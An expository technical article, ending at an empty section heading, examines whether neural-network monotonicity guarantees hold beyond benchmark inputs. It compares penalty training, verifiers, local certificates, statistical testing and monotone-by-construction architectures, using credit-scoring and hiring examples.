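# Whether guaranteed properties of neural networks, such as monotonicity, hold beyond benchmark inputs

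## What a guarantee covers and what a benchmark measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. Developers usually judge the fitted network by its accuracy on further examples from the same source. Some uses also require the network to obey a stated rule on every input it might receive, including inputs that nobody has collected. One such rule is monotonicity. A network is monotone in an input if raising that input, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the output. Other rules include robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the decision, and translation invariance, which means that shifting an image does not change its label.

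Developers can pursue a property such as monotonicity by penalizing violations during training, choosing an architecture that rules them out, proving the property after training, certifying it for single inputs, or testing. Each method supports a claim about a different set of inputs, and these claims are easy to confuse.

### Why anyone wants a monotone score

Credit scoring is the standard reason for wanting monotonicity. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, describes in *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) how a lender may approve every applicant above one cutoff, reject every applicant below another and set interest rates by score. If the score can rise as payments become more overdue, customers who are further behind can outrank those who are less behind. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?*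 (2023) points out that the less overdue customers may then gain by delaying payment. *Monotonicity Regularization* (Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from hiring, in which two applicants differ only in years of experience and the more experienced one should have an equal or higher chance of acceptance.

Sources differ on how strict the monotonicity requirement is. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, treats a credit model that breaks the constraint as inadmissible whatever its accuracy, so the constraint must hold for every input, not just on average over a validation set. Wurm (2026) writes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. FinRegLab, which developed its framework through discussions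 with banks, reports that some lenders generally require monotone relationships but allow exceptions where another relationship is strong and intuitive. Credit utilization, the share of available credit that a person uses, is a natural exception, because risk may be lower at average utilization than among people who almost never borrow or who have nearly exhausted their limits. The banks' account is probably closer to daily practice, but Tan's sets a strict standard of proof, because no finite test set can establish a claim about every input.

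Most applications require monotonicity in only some inputs. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) lists four monotone features out of 13 in COMPAS (a dataset of recidivism risk scores), five out of 28 in a dataset of loan defaults, and eight out of 280 in Blog Feedback, a regression dataset.

### The network and the property

Each unit in a feed-forward network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer is usually a plain weighted sum, so the whole network is piecewise linear. This means the input space splits into regions, the output is a linear function of the inputs inside each region, and the slope changes only where some unit switches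 between zero and positive output.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, define the property on a box, meaning the set of inputs in which every feature lies between a lower and an upper limit. Split the input $x$ into the features $x_\alpha$ that should be monotone and the remaining features $x_{\neg\alpha}$. The function $f$ is partially monotone in $x_\alpha$ if

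$$f(x_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \le f(x'_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \quad\text{whenever}\quad x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha,$$

where the second inequality holds feature by feature and both inputs lie in the box. If $\alpha$ contains every feature, $f$ is monotone without qualification. The box is the domain of the guarantee, the set of inputs over which the property is asserted. Other domains are possible, such as all real vectors or a small ball around one input.

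The remaining features have to stay fixed, which is easy to get wrong in a formal specification. In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) specify a falling output by requiring that the output not rise from one input to another whenever feature $i$ of the second is at least as large as feature $i$ of the first. They leave the other features free to differ. Read literally, this is a far stronger condition than monotonicity. If two inputs agree on feature $i$, the condition applies in both directions, so their outputs must be equal and the output can depend only on feature $i$. Boetius and Leue presumably meant the usual definition, but a verifier would check the stronger condition.

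On a box, $f$ is monotone in $x_i$ exactly when the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as $x_i$ alone increases, is nowhere negative. A ReLU network has no derivative at the kinks between regions, but it is continuous, so checking the slope inside each region is enough. This equivalence holds on a box because the straight line between the two inputs of any pair stays inside the box. It doesn't hold on a scattered set of data points, because the slope can be non-negative at every point while the output still decreases between points.

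### Three questions about one score

A benchmark score measures how accurate a model is on test data. Checking whether a property holds on that data requires a separate measurement, the violation rate, which is the fraction of tested points (or of tested ordered pairs) at which the property fails. Monteiro and colleagues compute it as the share of points where some monotone feature has a negative slope, and they report it alongside accuracy, separately for training data, test data and random points. Even a violation rate of zero does not establish that the property holds on every input in a stated domain.

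A network that returns 0.5 for everyone is perfectly monotone and useless as a predictor. For the opposite case, take a hiring score with two inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, where $x_1$ is years of relevant experience and $x_2$ is current salary. The employer wants the score never to fall with experience and has no view about salary. Training has produced

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1.8).$$

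This is a small ReLU network, since $x_1$ is never negative and so equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. While $x_1+x_2$ is below 1.8, the second term is zero and the score is just $x_1$, with slope 1 in experience. Above 1.8 the slope is $1-2=-1$. At the top salary, $x_2=1$, the score rises to 0.8 at $x_1=0.8$ and then falls to 0.6 at $x_1=1$. The pair $(0.8, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ is therefore a counterexample to monotonicity, and an applicant with the most experience and the highest salary would score 0.2 higher by leaving some experience off the application.

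Suppose that well-paid veterans never applied for this job, so every past applicant has $x_1+x_2$ below 1.5, and that the correct score is $x_1$. The network then makes no errors on past applicants and doesn't violate monotonicity at any of them. It therefore does perfectly on the first two questions, but the answer to the third is still no.

The employer's next results depend on where the new inputs come from. Held-out inputs come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. They also lie below 1.5, so even a million of them would not show how the network behaves above that value.

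Under distribution shift, the inputs a model receives in use differ from those used to train and test it. FinRegLab describes a standing cause of this in lending. A lender's records of its own loans cover people whom its earlier rules had already selected for low risk, while the new model has to score everyone who applies. If the employer's next applicants are spread evenly over the unit square, some fall in the bad corner, a triangle with two sides of length 0.2. This triangle fills 2% of the square, so the violation rate measured by slopes is 2%. The rate measured by pairs is lower. If a salary and two levels of experience are drawn at random, the more experienced applicant gets the lower score about 0.5% of the time. A violation rate therefore means little unless its author says which points or pairs were drawn, and how.

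Adversarially chosen inputs come from someone looking for a failure, whether a tester or an applicant with something to gain, so the small size of the corner gives little protection against them. The same construction with ten inputs, $x_1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{10}-9.8)$, still falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as $x_1$ rises from 0.8 to 1 with the other nine inputs equal to 1. The corner where it decreases fills $0.2^{10}/10!$ of the box, about three parts in a hundred trillion. Uniform sampling is very unlikely to find that corner, but an applicant with the maximum value on every input falls in it.

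Plots can mislead in the same way. With salary held at 0.5, a graph of $f$ against experience is a rising straight line. Liu and colleagues show a network trained on COMPAS that passes such a check at one data point when each monotone feature is varied separately, but has a counterexample when the features are varied together. Checking one feature at a time is sufficient only if the check covers every setting of the others.

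### Proofs, verifiers and the second meaning of "benchmark"

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, define guaranteeing a property as establishing that no counterexample exists. They call a property local if its definition depends on particular data points and global if it also applies away from the data. Monotonicity over a whole box of inputs is global, and a counterexample to it is a pair of inputs. For example, if a model's score must not fall as experience rises, a counterexample is an applicant who scores 0.6 and an otherwise identical applicant with less experience who scores 0.8.

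A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has a property for every input in a set, or to find a counterexample. It may also answer "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two usual criteria for verifiers. A sound verifier never reports that a false property is true, and a complete one proves every true property, given enough time. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Boetius and Leue instead use "complete" for a verifier that always terminates. A certificate is a proved statement that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

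Verification researchers also use benchmarks, but theirs measure how well verifiers perform. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which a benchmark is a set of queries, each made up of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A verifier scores by proving the property or by producing a valid counterexample. One group of contributors says that most existing benchmarks cover either small sets around data samples or part of the space of possible inputs. The monotonicity queries from Collins Aerospace, for networks that estimate how much working life a component has left, are of the first kind. They start at randomly picked test points and consider shifts of 5% to 20%, so a verifier could prove every one of them and leave most of the input space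 unexamined.

### What each route can assert

The table applies five routes to the hiring score. Its last row assumes 1,000 independently drawn past applicants and no violation among them.

| Route | What it can assert | Inputs covered | Outcome for the hiring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty training | Nothing proved | None | The penalty is zero on all past applicants |
| Monotone by construction | The property, for every setting of the parameters | All inputs | Training could not have produced this network |
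| Verifier | A proof or a counterexample | A stated box | True if both inputs stay below 0.9, false on the full square |
| Local certificate | A proof | A ball around one input | True if both inputs stay within 0.4 of (0.5, 0.5) |
| Test | An upper bound on the violation rate, with stated confidence | The distribution sampled | Below 0.3% among past applicants, at 95% confidence |

Penalty training adds a term to the training loss that grows when the property fails at sampled points. If those points come from past applicants, the term is already zero for the hiring score, so it does not help correct the failure in the corner. Sampling points from elsewhere might help. Monteiro and colleagues note that a penalized network still carries no guarantee unless someone verifies it afterwards.

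A network that is monotone by construction is monotone before training starts and stays so whatever the data look like. The guarantee covers all inputs, provided they are of the kind the proof assumes. Tan, for instance, proves monotonicity for histories of non-negative exposures, such as balances or credit used.

Both of the verifier's results in the table are correct. If neither input exceeds 0.9, their sum cannot exceed 1.8, so the smaller box excludes the bad corner. That box covers 81% of the square, and whoever deploys the network must either ensure it never receives inputs outside the box or accept that the proof does not apply to them.

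A large number of local certificates can be misleading. Every past applicant is at the center of a ball on which $f$ is monotone in experience. For an applicant with $x_1+x_2=s$, the proof holds as long as neither input changes by more than $(1.8-s)/2$, which is at least 0.15 for everyone in the data. A developer could truthfully report that 100% of test inputs have certificates, even though the score still falls as experience increases in the corner. A certificate also doesn't cover comparisons between an applicant inside its ball and one outside it, but monotonicity has to hold for those comparisons too.

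The bound in the last row follows from the probability that $n$ independent draws all pass, which is $(1-p)^n$ if the true violation rate is $p$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p$ of about $3/n$, or 0.3% for 1,000 draws. The bound is correct for past applicants, whose true rate is zero. It does not apply to applicants spread over the whole square, where the rate is 2%, or to anyone who deliberately seeks out the corner.

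One advantage of testing over the proofs is that a test can run on the deployed network itself. Szász and colleagues distinguish this network, whose outputs hardware and software compute with rounding, from the network as a function of real numbers, which verifiers analyze.

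## Penalties that enforce monotonicity at sampled points

Penalty training leaves the architecture alone and adds to the usual prediction error a weight $\gamma$ times

$$\Omega(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{i\in\alpha}\max\left(0,\,-\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the set of monotone inputs, $D$ is a distribution over inputs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution. A flat or rising slope adds nothing to the sum, and a falling slope adds the square of its steepness. The training program estimates the average from a batch of points at each step and adjusts the parameters to reduce it together with the prediction error.

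The formula does not specify $D$, and the choice of $D$ largely determines where the trained network is monotone. For the two-input hiring score, $\Omega$ is zero if $D$ is the distribution of past applicants. If $D$ is uniform over the unit square, 2% of the points fall in the bad corner, each with slope $-1$, so $\Omega=0.02$. With $\gamma=10{,}000$, the weight that Monteiro and colleagues use, this adds 200 to the loss, so training would strongly penalize the score's decrease in that corner.

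### Training points, random points and mixtures

The training points are the obvious place to compute such a penalty, and *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) does so. Unlike the formula above, its formula first adds up the slopes in all monotone inputs at each point, then penalizes only a negative total, without squaring it. If the output rises with slope 3 in one monotone input and falls with slope 1 in another, the total is 2 and there is no penalty, although monotonicity fails at that point. Later work avoids this problem by treating each input separately.

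Gupta and colleagues also used a stricter check than the slope at a point. For each record, they moved one monotone feature through its whole range in the training data and held the other features fixed. The record passed only if the prediction never moved in the wrong direction. On the Adult dataset, which uses census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, 85.6% of records passed. On a dataset of airline add-on sales, where the chance of a purchase should never rise with the price, 98.5% passed. Lattice networks, which interpolate between entries of look-up tables and are monotone by construction, scored 100% on both. Changing the feature moves each record away from where the penalty applied, so some failures are to be expected. Cancellation between slopes may have caused more failures on Adult, which has three monotone features, but can't have done so on the airline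 data, which has one.

They argue that some of the remaining violations are real signal. Education and income have a correlation of only 0.33 in the Adult data, so the true relationship may not be fully monotone. That is weak evidence, since a perfectly monotone relationship with a lot of noise would give a similar correlation. Whether the true relationship is monotone also doesn't matter to a lender or employer who wants monotonicity as a rule. The method remains in use. For example, *WTNN* (2025) adapts it to a survival model for vehicles and computes the penalty at the observed missions.

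Liu and colleagues instead draw 1,024 fresh points at each step, uniformly from the whole box of inputs. They expect these draws to cover the box well because training takes thousands of steps. That expectation is reasonable when there are only a few features, but their loan data has 28, and splitting each into a low half and a high half produces 268 million cells. Ten thousand steps give about ten million points, so most cells would never receive one.

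Uniform sampling also rarely reaches the interior of a high-dimensional ball, because almost all of the volume lies near the surface. Shrinking an $n$-dimensional ball to a fraction $r$ of its radius multiplies its volume by $r^n$, so the outer shell holds a share $1-r^n$ of the original volume. For $r=0.9$, that share is 19% in two dimensions, 65% in ten and 99.997% in a hundred. Monteiro and colleagues use this calculation to argue that Liu's penalty enforces monotonicity only near the boundary of the input space.

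The same arithmetic holds for a box, but real records are often near the boundary of a box too. A point is near the boundary if any one feature is near its minimum or maximum, which is common in records with hundreds of features. The distance between random points and data is more informative. In a box with 280 features, each scaled from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square distance from any given record to a uniform random point is at least $\sqrt{280/12}$, or about 4.8, whereas changing a single feature moves a record by at most 1. Real features also depend on one another, which confines the records to a small part of the box that uniform random points almost never hit.

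Monteiro and colleagues address this by sampling the space in between. They take a batch of training points, add an equal number of uniform random points, and draw 1,024 random pairs from the combined set. For each pair, they pick $\lambda$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the penalty at $\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x'$, a random position on the line segment joining the two points. About half of the pairs join a training point to a random point, a quarter join two training points, and a quarter join two random points.

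They illustrate the effect by mixing uniform points from a ball with its center. In high dimensions the share of mixed points outside radius $r$ is close to $1-r$, so about half of them lie within half the radius, where uniform sampling puts almost none. (Their exact formula, $(1-r^n)(1-r)$, is too high in low dimensions, but the high-dimensional limit is right.)

### What the choice of points did in experiments

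In 2022, Monteiro and colleagues compared the three penalties on COMPAS (13 inputs), a lending dataset (33 inputs) and Blog Feedback (280 inputs). They trained each kind of network 20 times, using the architecture from Liu and colleagues, and used slopes to measure violation rates on 10,000 uniformly random points, the training data and the test data. The table gives the average rates. Rates on the training data were close to those on the test data.

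| Dataset | Points checked | No penalty | Penalty at uniform points | Penalty at training points | Penalty at mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Random | 55.45% | 0.01% | 6.41% | 0.00% |
| COMPAS | Test | 92.84% | 2.16% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Lending | Random | 99.11% | 0.00% | 14.47% | 0.00% |
| Lending | Test | 100.00% | 6.94% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| Blog Feedback | Random | 76.17% | 0.05% | 3.86% | 0.00% |
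| Blog Feedback | Test | 76.29% | 78.99% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Blog Feedback is the clearest case. The uniform penalty cut violations on random points from 76.17% to 0.05%, and a developer who checked only such points would have thought the job done. On test points the rate was 78.99%, no better than with no penalty at all. Prediction error gave no warning, since the test error was 0.139 with and without the uniform penalty. (The error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.)

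The penalty at training points had the opposite weakness. It left violations at no more than 0.04% of points in any test set, but at 4% to 14% of random points. Whether that matters depends on the inputs the network receives in use. It could matter a great deal if applicants choose their inputs or a lender starts to serve a new kind of customer.

The violation rates for all three penalties don't reflect how steep the violations are. A slope of $-0.000001$ counts the same as a slope of $-1$, so a rate of 78.99% could describe a network with serious reversals or one that is nearly flat in the monotone inputs. Monteiro and colleagues don't report the size of the decreases.

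They also tested the penalties on synthetic data under distribution shift. They sampled a smaller set of hidden variables and multiplied them by a random matrix to produce 100 to 500 inputs, so the data filled only a thin slice of the input space. For the shifted test set, they replaced the matrix with a blend of 20% of the original and 80% of a new one, which raised prediction error roughly tenfold or more. With the uniform penalty, violations on the shifted test points were 3.49% at 100 inputs, 4.62% at 200, 11.36% at 400 and 19.90% at 500, while violations on random points never exceeded 0.02%. With the penalty at training points, violations on the shifted test points stayed low until 500 inputs, where they rose to 5.57%. With the mixture penalty, they stayed below 0.5% throughout.

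Monteiro and colleagues attribute the growth to dimension, but the experiment also raised the number of monotone inputs from 20 to 100, and a point counts as a violation if even one of those inputs has a negative slope. If each monotone input failed independently at the rate implied by the first figure, about 0.18%, 100 of them would give a violation rate of 16%. Much of the rise from 3.49% to 19.90% could therefore come from the way violations are counted. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between penalties at the same size, and at 500 inputs the mixture still has a lower violation rate, 0.42% compared with 19.90%.

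The mixture penalty gave low violation rates on both random points and data in the same network, with little or no loss of accuracy on most of these tasks, but it did not make the networks monotone. On Blog Feedback, a violation rate of 0.02% on 6,904 test points is one or two points per training run, so at least some of the 20 networks have known counterexamples. When a network has no violations in 10,000 uniform draws, its true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, and this bound applies only to uniform inputs. The shift experiment covered only one kind of shift, in synthetic data.

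### When a zero penalty rules out violations

Some papers make a stronger claim for these methods, that a penalty of zero guarantees monotonicity everywhere. Liu and colleagues claim this for their uniform penalty, and Seow (2026) gives the full argument in *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*. A catastrophe bond pays investors well unless a disaster causes losses above a set threshold, in which case they lose some or all of their money. Its price should fall as disasters become more frequent or interest rates rise, and should rise with the threshold. Seow proposes a penalty for each of these three relationships, averaged over a distribution that gives positive probability to every region of the input space, however small.

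If the slope varies continuously, a zero average penalty means that no violation exists. Suppose the slope had the wrong sign at some point. By continuity, it would also have the wrong sign throughout a small neighborhood of that point. The distribution gives that neighborhood positive probability, and the penalty is never negative, so the average would be positive.

This is correct, and it extends to ReLU networks, whose slopes jump at the kinks. Each linear region has positive volume and a constant slope, so one negative slope again makes the average penalty positive. The condition on the distribution is essential because an average over training records gives no weight to the gaps between them. The argument therefore does not apply to Gupta's penalty, but it does apply to the exact uniform average and to the exact average over mixtures, since mixtures can fall anywhere in the box.

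In practice, nobody computes the exact average. Liu and colleagues call it intractable and replace it with an average over 1,024 sampled points. A sampled penalty of zero shows only that the slopes were acceptable at those points. For the ten-input version of the hiring score, the exact uniform penalty is positive, as the proof requires, but only about $3\times10^{-14}$, because the bad corner is so small. Over ten thousand training steps with 1,024 points each, the chance of sampling even one point in that corner is about three in ten million. The sampled penalty would almost certainly be zero at every step, and the score would still fall by 0.2.

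Such failures can occur even with a single input. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes a one-input test in which training enforced monotonicity on a fixed grid of 200 points and evaluation used 10,000. The penalty on the grid vanished, but violations persisted between grid points. The network had in effect overfitted the constraint, as networks can overfit training labels. The 95% bound for independent test draws therefore doesn't apply to points used in the penalty, because training has already adjusted the network to pass at those points.

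The alternative proposed there replaces the inequality with an equality that requires the slope to equal a learned non-negative quantity. It was the only penalty-like method with no violations in any run of the one-input test. Its compliance also worsened in tests with more inputs, as the grid covered the input space more sparsely.

There is a second gap between the theorem and practice, which would remain even with an exact average. Suppose the data favor a slope of $-1$ in some region and the network can choose the slope $s$ freely there. With the squared penalty, training minimizes

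$$(s+1)^2+\gamma\max(0,-s)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $s=-1/(1+\gamma)$. That is negative for every finite weight. With $\gamma=10{,}000$ the slope is about $-0.0001$, which is tiny but still a violation. Without the square, as in the formulas of Gupta and Seow, the minimum in this example is exactly zero once $\gamma$ reaches 2. Seow proves that the best penalized loss approaches the best loss of any monotone network as the weights go to infinity. The theorem does not cover a network trained with a finite weight, on sampled points, by a method that may stop short of the minimum.

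When Liu and colleagues used the plain squared penalty, the smallest slope their verifier found was always slightly negative, so they added a small margin $b$. The modified term is printed as $\max(b,-\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, which is constant for slopes above $-b$ and so would not correct the slightly negative ones. They presumably meant $\max(0,\,b-\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, which penalizes any slope below $b$. Even with the margin, they relied on a verifier for the guarantee and raised the penalty's weight until the network passed.

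Seow leaves training a network with the proposed penalty to future work. The study's unpenalized network had an average pricing error of 0.403% on 90,000 held-out simulated bonds, but its prices did not fall consistently as interest rates rose, as they should. The penalty might reduce these small violations of monotonicity.

### How recent methods measured compliance

Penalty methods from 2025 and 2026 check very different things, and some of their compliance figures are weak evidence of monotonicity as defined here. The simplest case is *GC-ART* (2026), which corrects the lighting of images with a learned brightness curve. Its penalty compares the curve's values at neighboring points on a 32-point grid. The penalty does not detect a dip that starts and ends between two grid points, so it does not guarantee global monotonicity, as the method's description acknowledges.

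Yi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *MonoM*, used a monotonicity penalty to train a network that estimates how many rows a database query will return, which helps the database choose an efficient way to run the query. Loosening a condition, say from films made before 1967 to those made before 1968, should never lower the estimate. They computed the penalty on 5,000 generated pairs of queries and measured compliance on 90,028 pairs. Without the penalty, 90.4% of the pairs were in the right order. With it, between 92.1% and 92.4% were, depending on the penalty's weight, so even the best setting left almost 7,000 pairs in the wrong order. They call the gain significant in their conclusion, but "relatively modest", the phrase they use when reporting results for the smallest weight, describes it better.

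The form of their penalty may explain part of this. It passes the difference between two estimates through a steep S-shaped curve, which turns it into a number near 0 or 1, and then penalizes the pair if that number indicates the wrong order. At the steepest setting they tried, even a pair that is wrong by 1% lies on the flat part of the curve. The penalty for that pair is close to its maximum but hardly changes when the estimates change, so it gives training almost no information about how to fix the order. A slope penalty instead corrects larger violations more strongly.

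*DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) departs further from the definition of monotonicity. For each monotone feature, it fits a straight line to the network's predictions in a batch. It then sorts the batch by prediction and penalizes each step in which the prediction rises by less than the line does. Records in a batch differ in all their features, so the comparison never holds the other features fixed.

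As published, this penalty favors straight lines, whether they rise or fall. Suppose a single feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A network that computes $x^2$ is increasing on these values, with outputs 0, 1 and 4, but it incurs a penalty because the fitted line has slope 2 and the first step rises by only 1. A network that computes $-x$ falls at every step but incurs no penalty, because its sorted predictions lie exactly on the fitted line, which has slope $-1$. Salim and colleagues expect the fitted slope to be positive for a monotone feature, but their algorithm does not enforce this.

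Their compliance score, which they use to choose the penalty's weight, is the share of neighboring predictions in the sorted batch that follow the line, so it has the same flaw. The main results concern prediction error. On ride-hailing trips in Chicago, the mean squared error fell by as much as 36% for one network and feature, although other error measures sometimes got worse. This is some evidence that the penalty can act as a useful regularizer (a term that discourages overfitting), but not that the networks are monotone.

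In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) counted monotonicity violations directly and found them in penalty-trained models but not in a recurrent network that is monotone by construction.

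## Architectures that are monotone by construction

Tan found no violations in the recurrent network because no setting of its parameters can produce one. The oldest way to guarantee monotonicity in an ordinary feed-forward network is to use only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. (An activation function, such as ReLU, is the simple function each unit applies to its weighted sum.) Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, trace the technique to 1993, and Tan reports that a credit bureau has patented a recurrent version for credit-risk indicators.

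### Why the signs of the weights are enough

Take two inputs with $x\le x'$ in every feature and follow both through the network. Let $h^{(0)}(x)=x$, and let each layer compute

$$h^{(\ell+1)}=\sigma\left(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)}+b^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $W^{(\ell)}$ holds the weights, $b^{(\ell)}$ the biases, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The proof goes layer by layer.

1. At the input, $h^{(0)}(x)\le h^{(0)}(x')$ by assumption.
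2. Suppose that every unit in layer $\ell$ gives at least as large an output for $x'$ as for $x$. Multiplying these inequalities by non-negative weights preserves them, and so does adding them up. Therefore $W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)}(x)\le W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)}(x')$.
3. Adding the same bias to both sides changes nothing.
4. Since $\sigma$ never decreases, applying it to both sides also preserves the order. The inequality now holds for layer $\ell+1$, and repeating steps 2 to 4 carries it to the output.

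*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof for a network with one input, and the proof works the same way with many inputs.

No step depends on training data, prediction error or a range of inputs, so the result holds for every pair of real vectors. It also holds after any retraining, because training adjusts an unrestricted number $v$ and the network uses $|v|$ or $v^2$ as its weight. The weight is non-negative for every $v$, so the network stays monotone even if the new data are mislabelled or someone has tampered with them. Training under this constraint could not have produced the two-input hiring score, because its last layer has a weight of $-2$.

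The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding can break monotonicity. It also assumes that every layer between input and output is monotone, so it doesn't cover a whole language model in which only some layers are monotone, as in *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026).

A classifier's last step can also break monotonicity. Runje and Shankaranarayana allow the network to end in a sigmoid, which turns one score into a probability, or a softmax, which turns several scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A sigmoid preserves monotonicity, but a softmax may not. If there are only two classes, A and B, and a rise in some input adds 1 to A's score and 2 to B's, the probability of A falls even though both scores are monotone, as the proof requires.

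### Inputs with no required direction

Runje and Shankaranarayana's method can leave some inputs unconstrained. They label each input 1 if the output should never fall as that input rises, $-1$ if the output should never rise, and 0 if either is acceptable. The first layer uses $|w|$ for inputs labelled 1, $-|w|$ for those labelled $-1$, and the unrestricted $w$ for those labelled 0. All later layers use non-negative weights.

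This works because partial monotonicity only compares inputs that agree on the free features. Those features add the same constant to a first-layer unit for both inputs, so they act like a bias and step 3 applies. Raising an input labelled $-1$ pushes every first-layer unit down, and the later layers pass the decrease on. In a second version, an arbitrary network processes the free features first and feeds its results into the monotone layers. This lets a developer combine, for example, an unconstrained image network with two measurements in which the output must be monotone.

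The output can rise or fall with a free feature $z$, even though the weights in later layers are non-negative. An unrestricted weight on $z$ is equivalent to two non-negative weights, one on $z$ and one on $-z$, so the network is a fully monotone network whose inputs include both $z$ and $-z$. Raising $z$ lowers $-z$, so one list of these inputs can be at least as large as another in every entry only if both have the same $z$. Monotonicity in these inputs therefore doesn't restrict how the output changes with $z$.

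### Why ReLU alone cannot level off

If all the activation functions are ReLUs, non-negative weights make the network convex as well as monotone, so its slope along a straight line never decreases. This is because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying ReLU to a convex function gives another convex function. Such a network cannot represent a relationship that rises and then levels off, such as one where the tenth year of experience adds less to a score than the first.

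Adding hidden units doesn't help, because the network's output is still a convex function of its input. Suppose the correct curve is $\min(x,1)$ for $x$ between 0 and 2, which rises to 1 and then stays there. The value of a convex function at $x=1$ is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. If the network is within $e$ of the correct values at both ends (0 and 1), its output at $x=1$ is at most $0.5+e$. The correct value there is 1, so the error at $x=1$ is at least $0.5-e$. A network of any size therefore has an error of at least 0.25 at one of these three points. Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same problem with $x^3$ between $-1$ and 1, where going from 2 hidden units to 32 hardly improved the fit.

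The network is convex in all its inputs together, which also restricts the features that aren't required to be monotone. For example, it can represent a U-shaped risk estimate that is lowest at average credit utilization, but not a hump-shaped credit score that is highest there.

Developers used to avoid the problem with bounded activation functions such as the sigmoid, which is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones. These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region, but they are hard to train. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* explains that positive and negative terms no longer cancel in a unit's weighted sum, so the sums grow large and push the sigmoids onto their flat ends, where the gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust parameters) is almost zero. In a one-input test with four layers, the average gradient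 was 0.0019 with sigmoids and 3.54 with ReLU. With ten layers, the ReLU gradient rose to 3,311.

How the weights are kept non-negative also matters. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, tried resetting negative weights to zero every 30 passes through the data. About a third of the weights ended up at exactly zero, and $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the network explains, fell from 0.98 to 0.76. Fingerhut et al. used absolute values instead.

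A network built from bounded activations has a bounded output, so its output must eventually flatten out beyond the data, even if the true relationship keeps rising.

### Mixing and reflecting activation functions

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU and derive two more activation functions from it. The first is its reflection, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=\min(z,0)$, which is concave. The second limits $z$ to the range from $-1$ to 1. Each layer divides its units among the three functions. All three are non-decreasing, so the monotonicity proof still holds. A single reflected unit fits the earlier example exactly, since $\min(x,1)=1+\min(x-1,0)$.

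They also prove that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as desired on a compact (closed and bounded) set, using no more layers than inputs. This approximation guarantee holds only on that set. Outside it, the network is still monotone but may be far from the function it was meant to approximate.

*Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* shows that the bounded function is unnecessary and that four layers are enough for any number of inputs, provided that the activations alternate between ReLU and its reflection. The two together can imitate a step:

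$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\min(\alpha x,0)+1\bigr).$$

This function equals 1 for $x\ge 0$ and 0 for $x\le -1/\alpha$, so it becomes a sharp step as $\alpha$ grows. To fit a finite set of points with monotone labels, the first layer uses such steps to mark half-spaces of the input. The second layer combines these half-spaces into smaller regions. For each data point, the third layer marks a region that contains exactly the data points whose labels are at least as high. The last layer adds a non-negative amount for each region, which reproduces every label.

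Surprisingly, ReLU alone works if all the weights are non-positive and the number of layers is even. Two sign reversals cancel, so the network is still non-decreasing, and reversing the signs around a ReLU has the same effect as reflecting it. The version recommended in the paper removes the restriction on weights altogether. Each layer splits its weight matrix into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$ and computes

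$$W^+\sigma(x)+W^-\sigma(-x)+b.$$

The first term never decreases as $x$ increases. Neither does the second, because $\sigma(-x)$ never increases and the weights in $W^-$ are negative or zero. Training can therefore switch between the two shapes by changing the sign of a weight. In the one-input test, the average gradient ranged from 0.010 at four layers to 1.259 at ten.

### Lattices, integrals and splines

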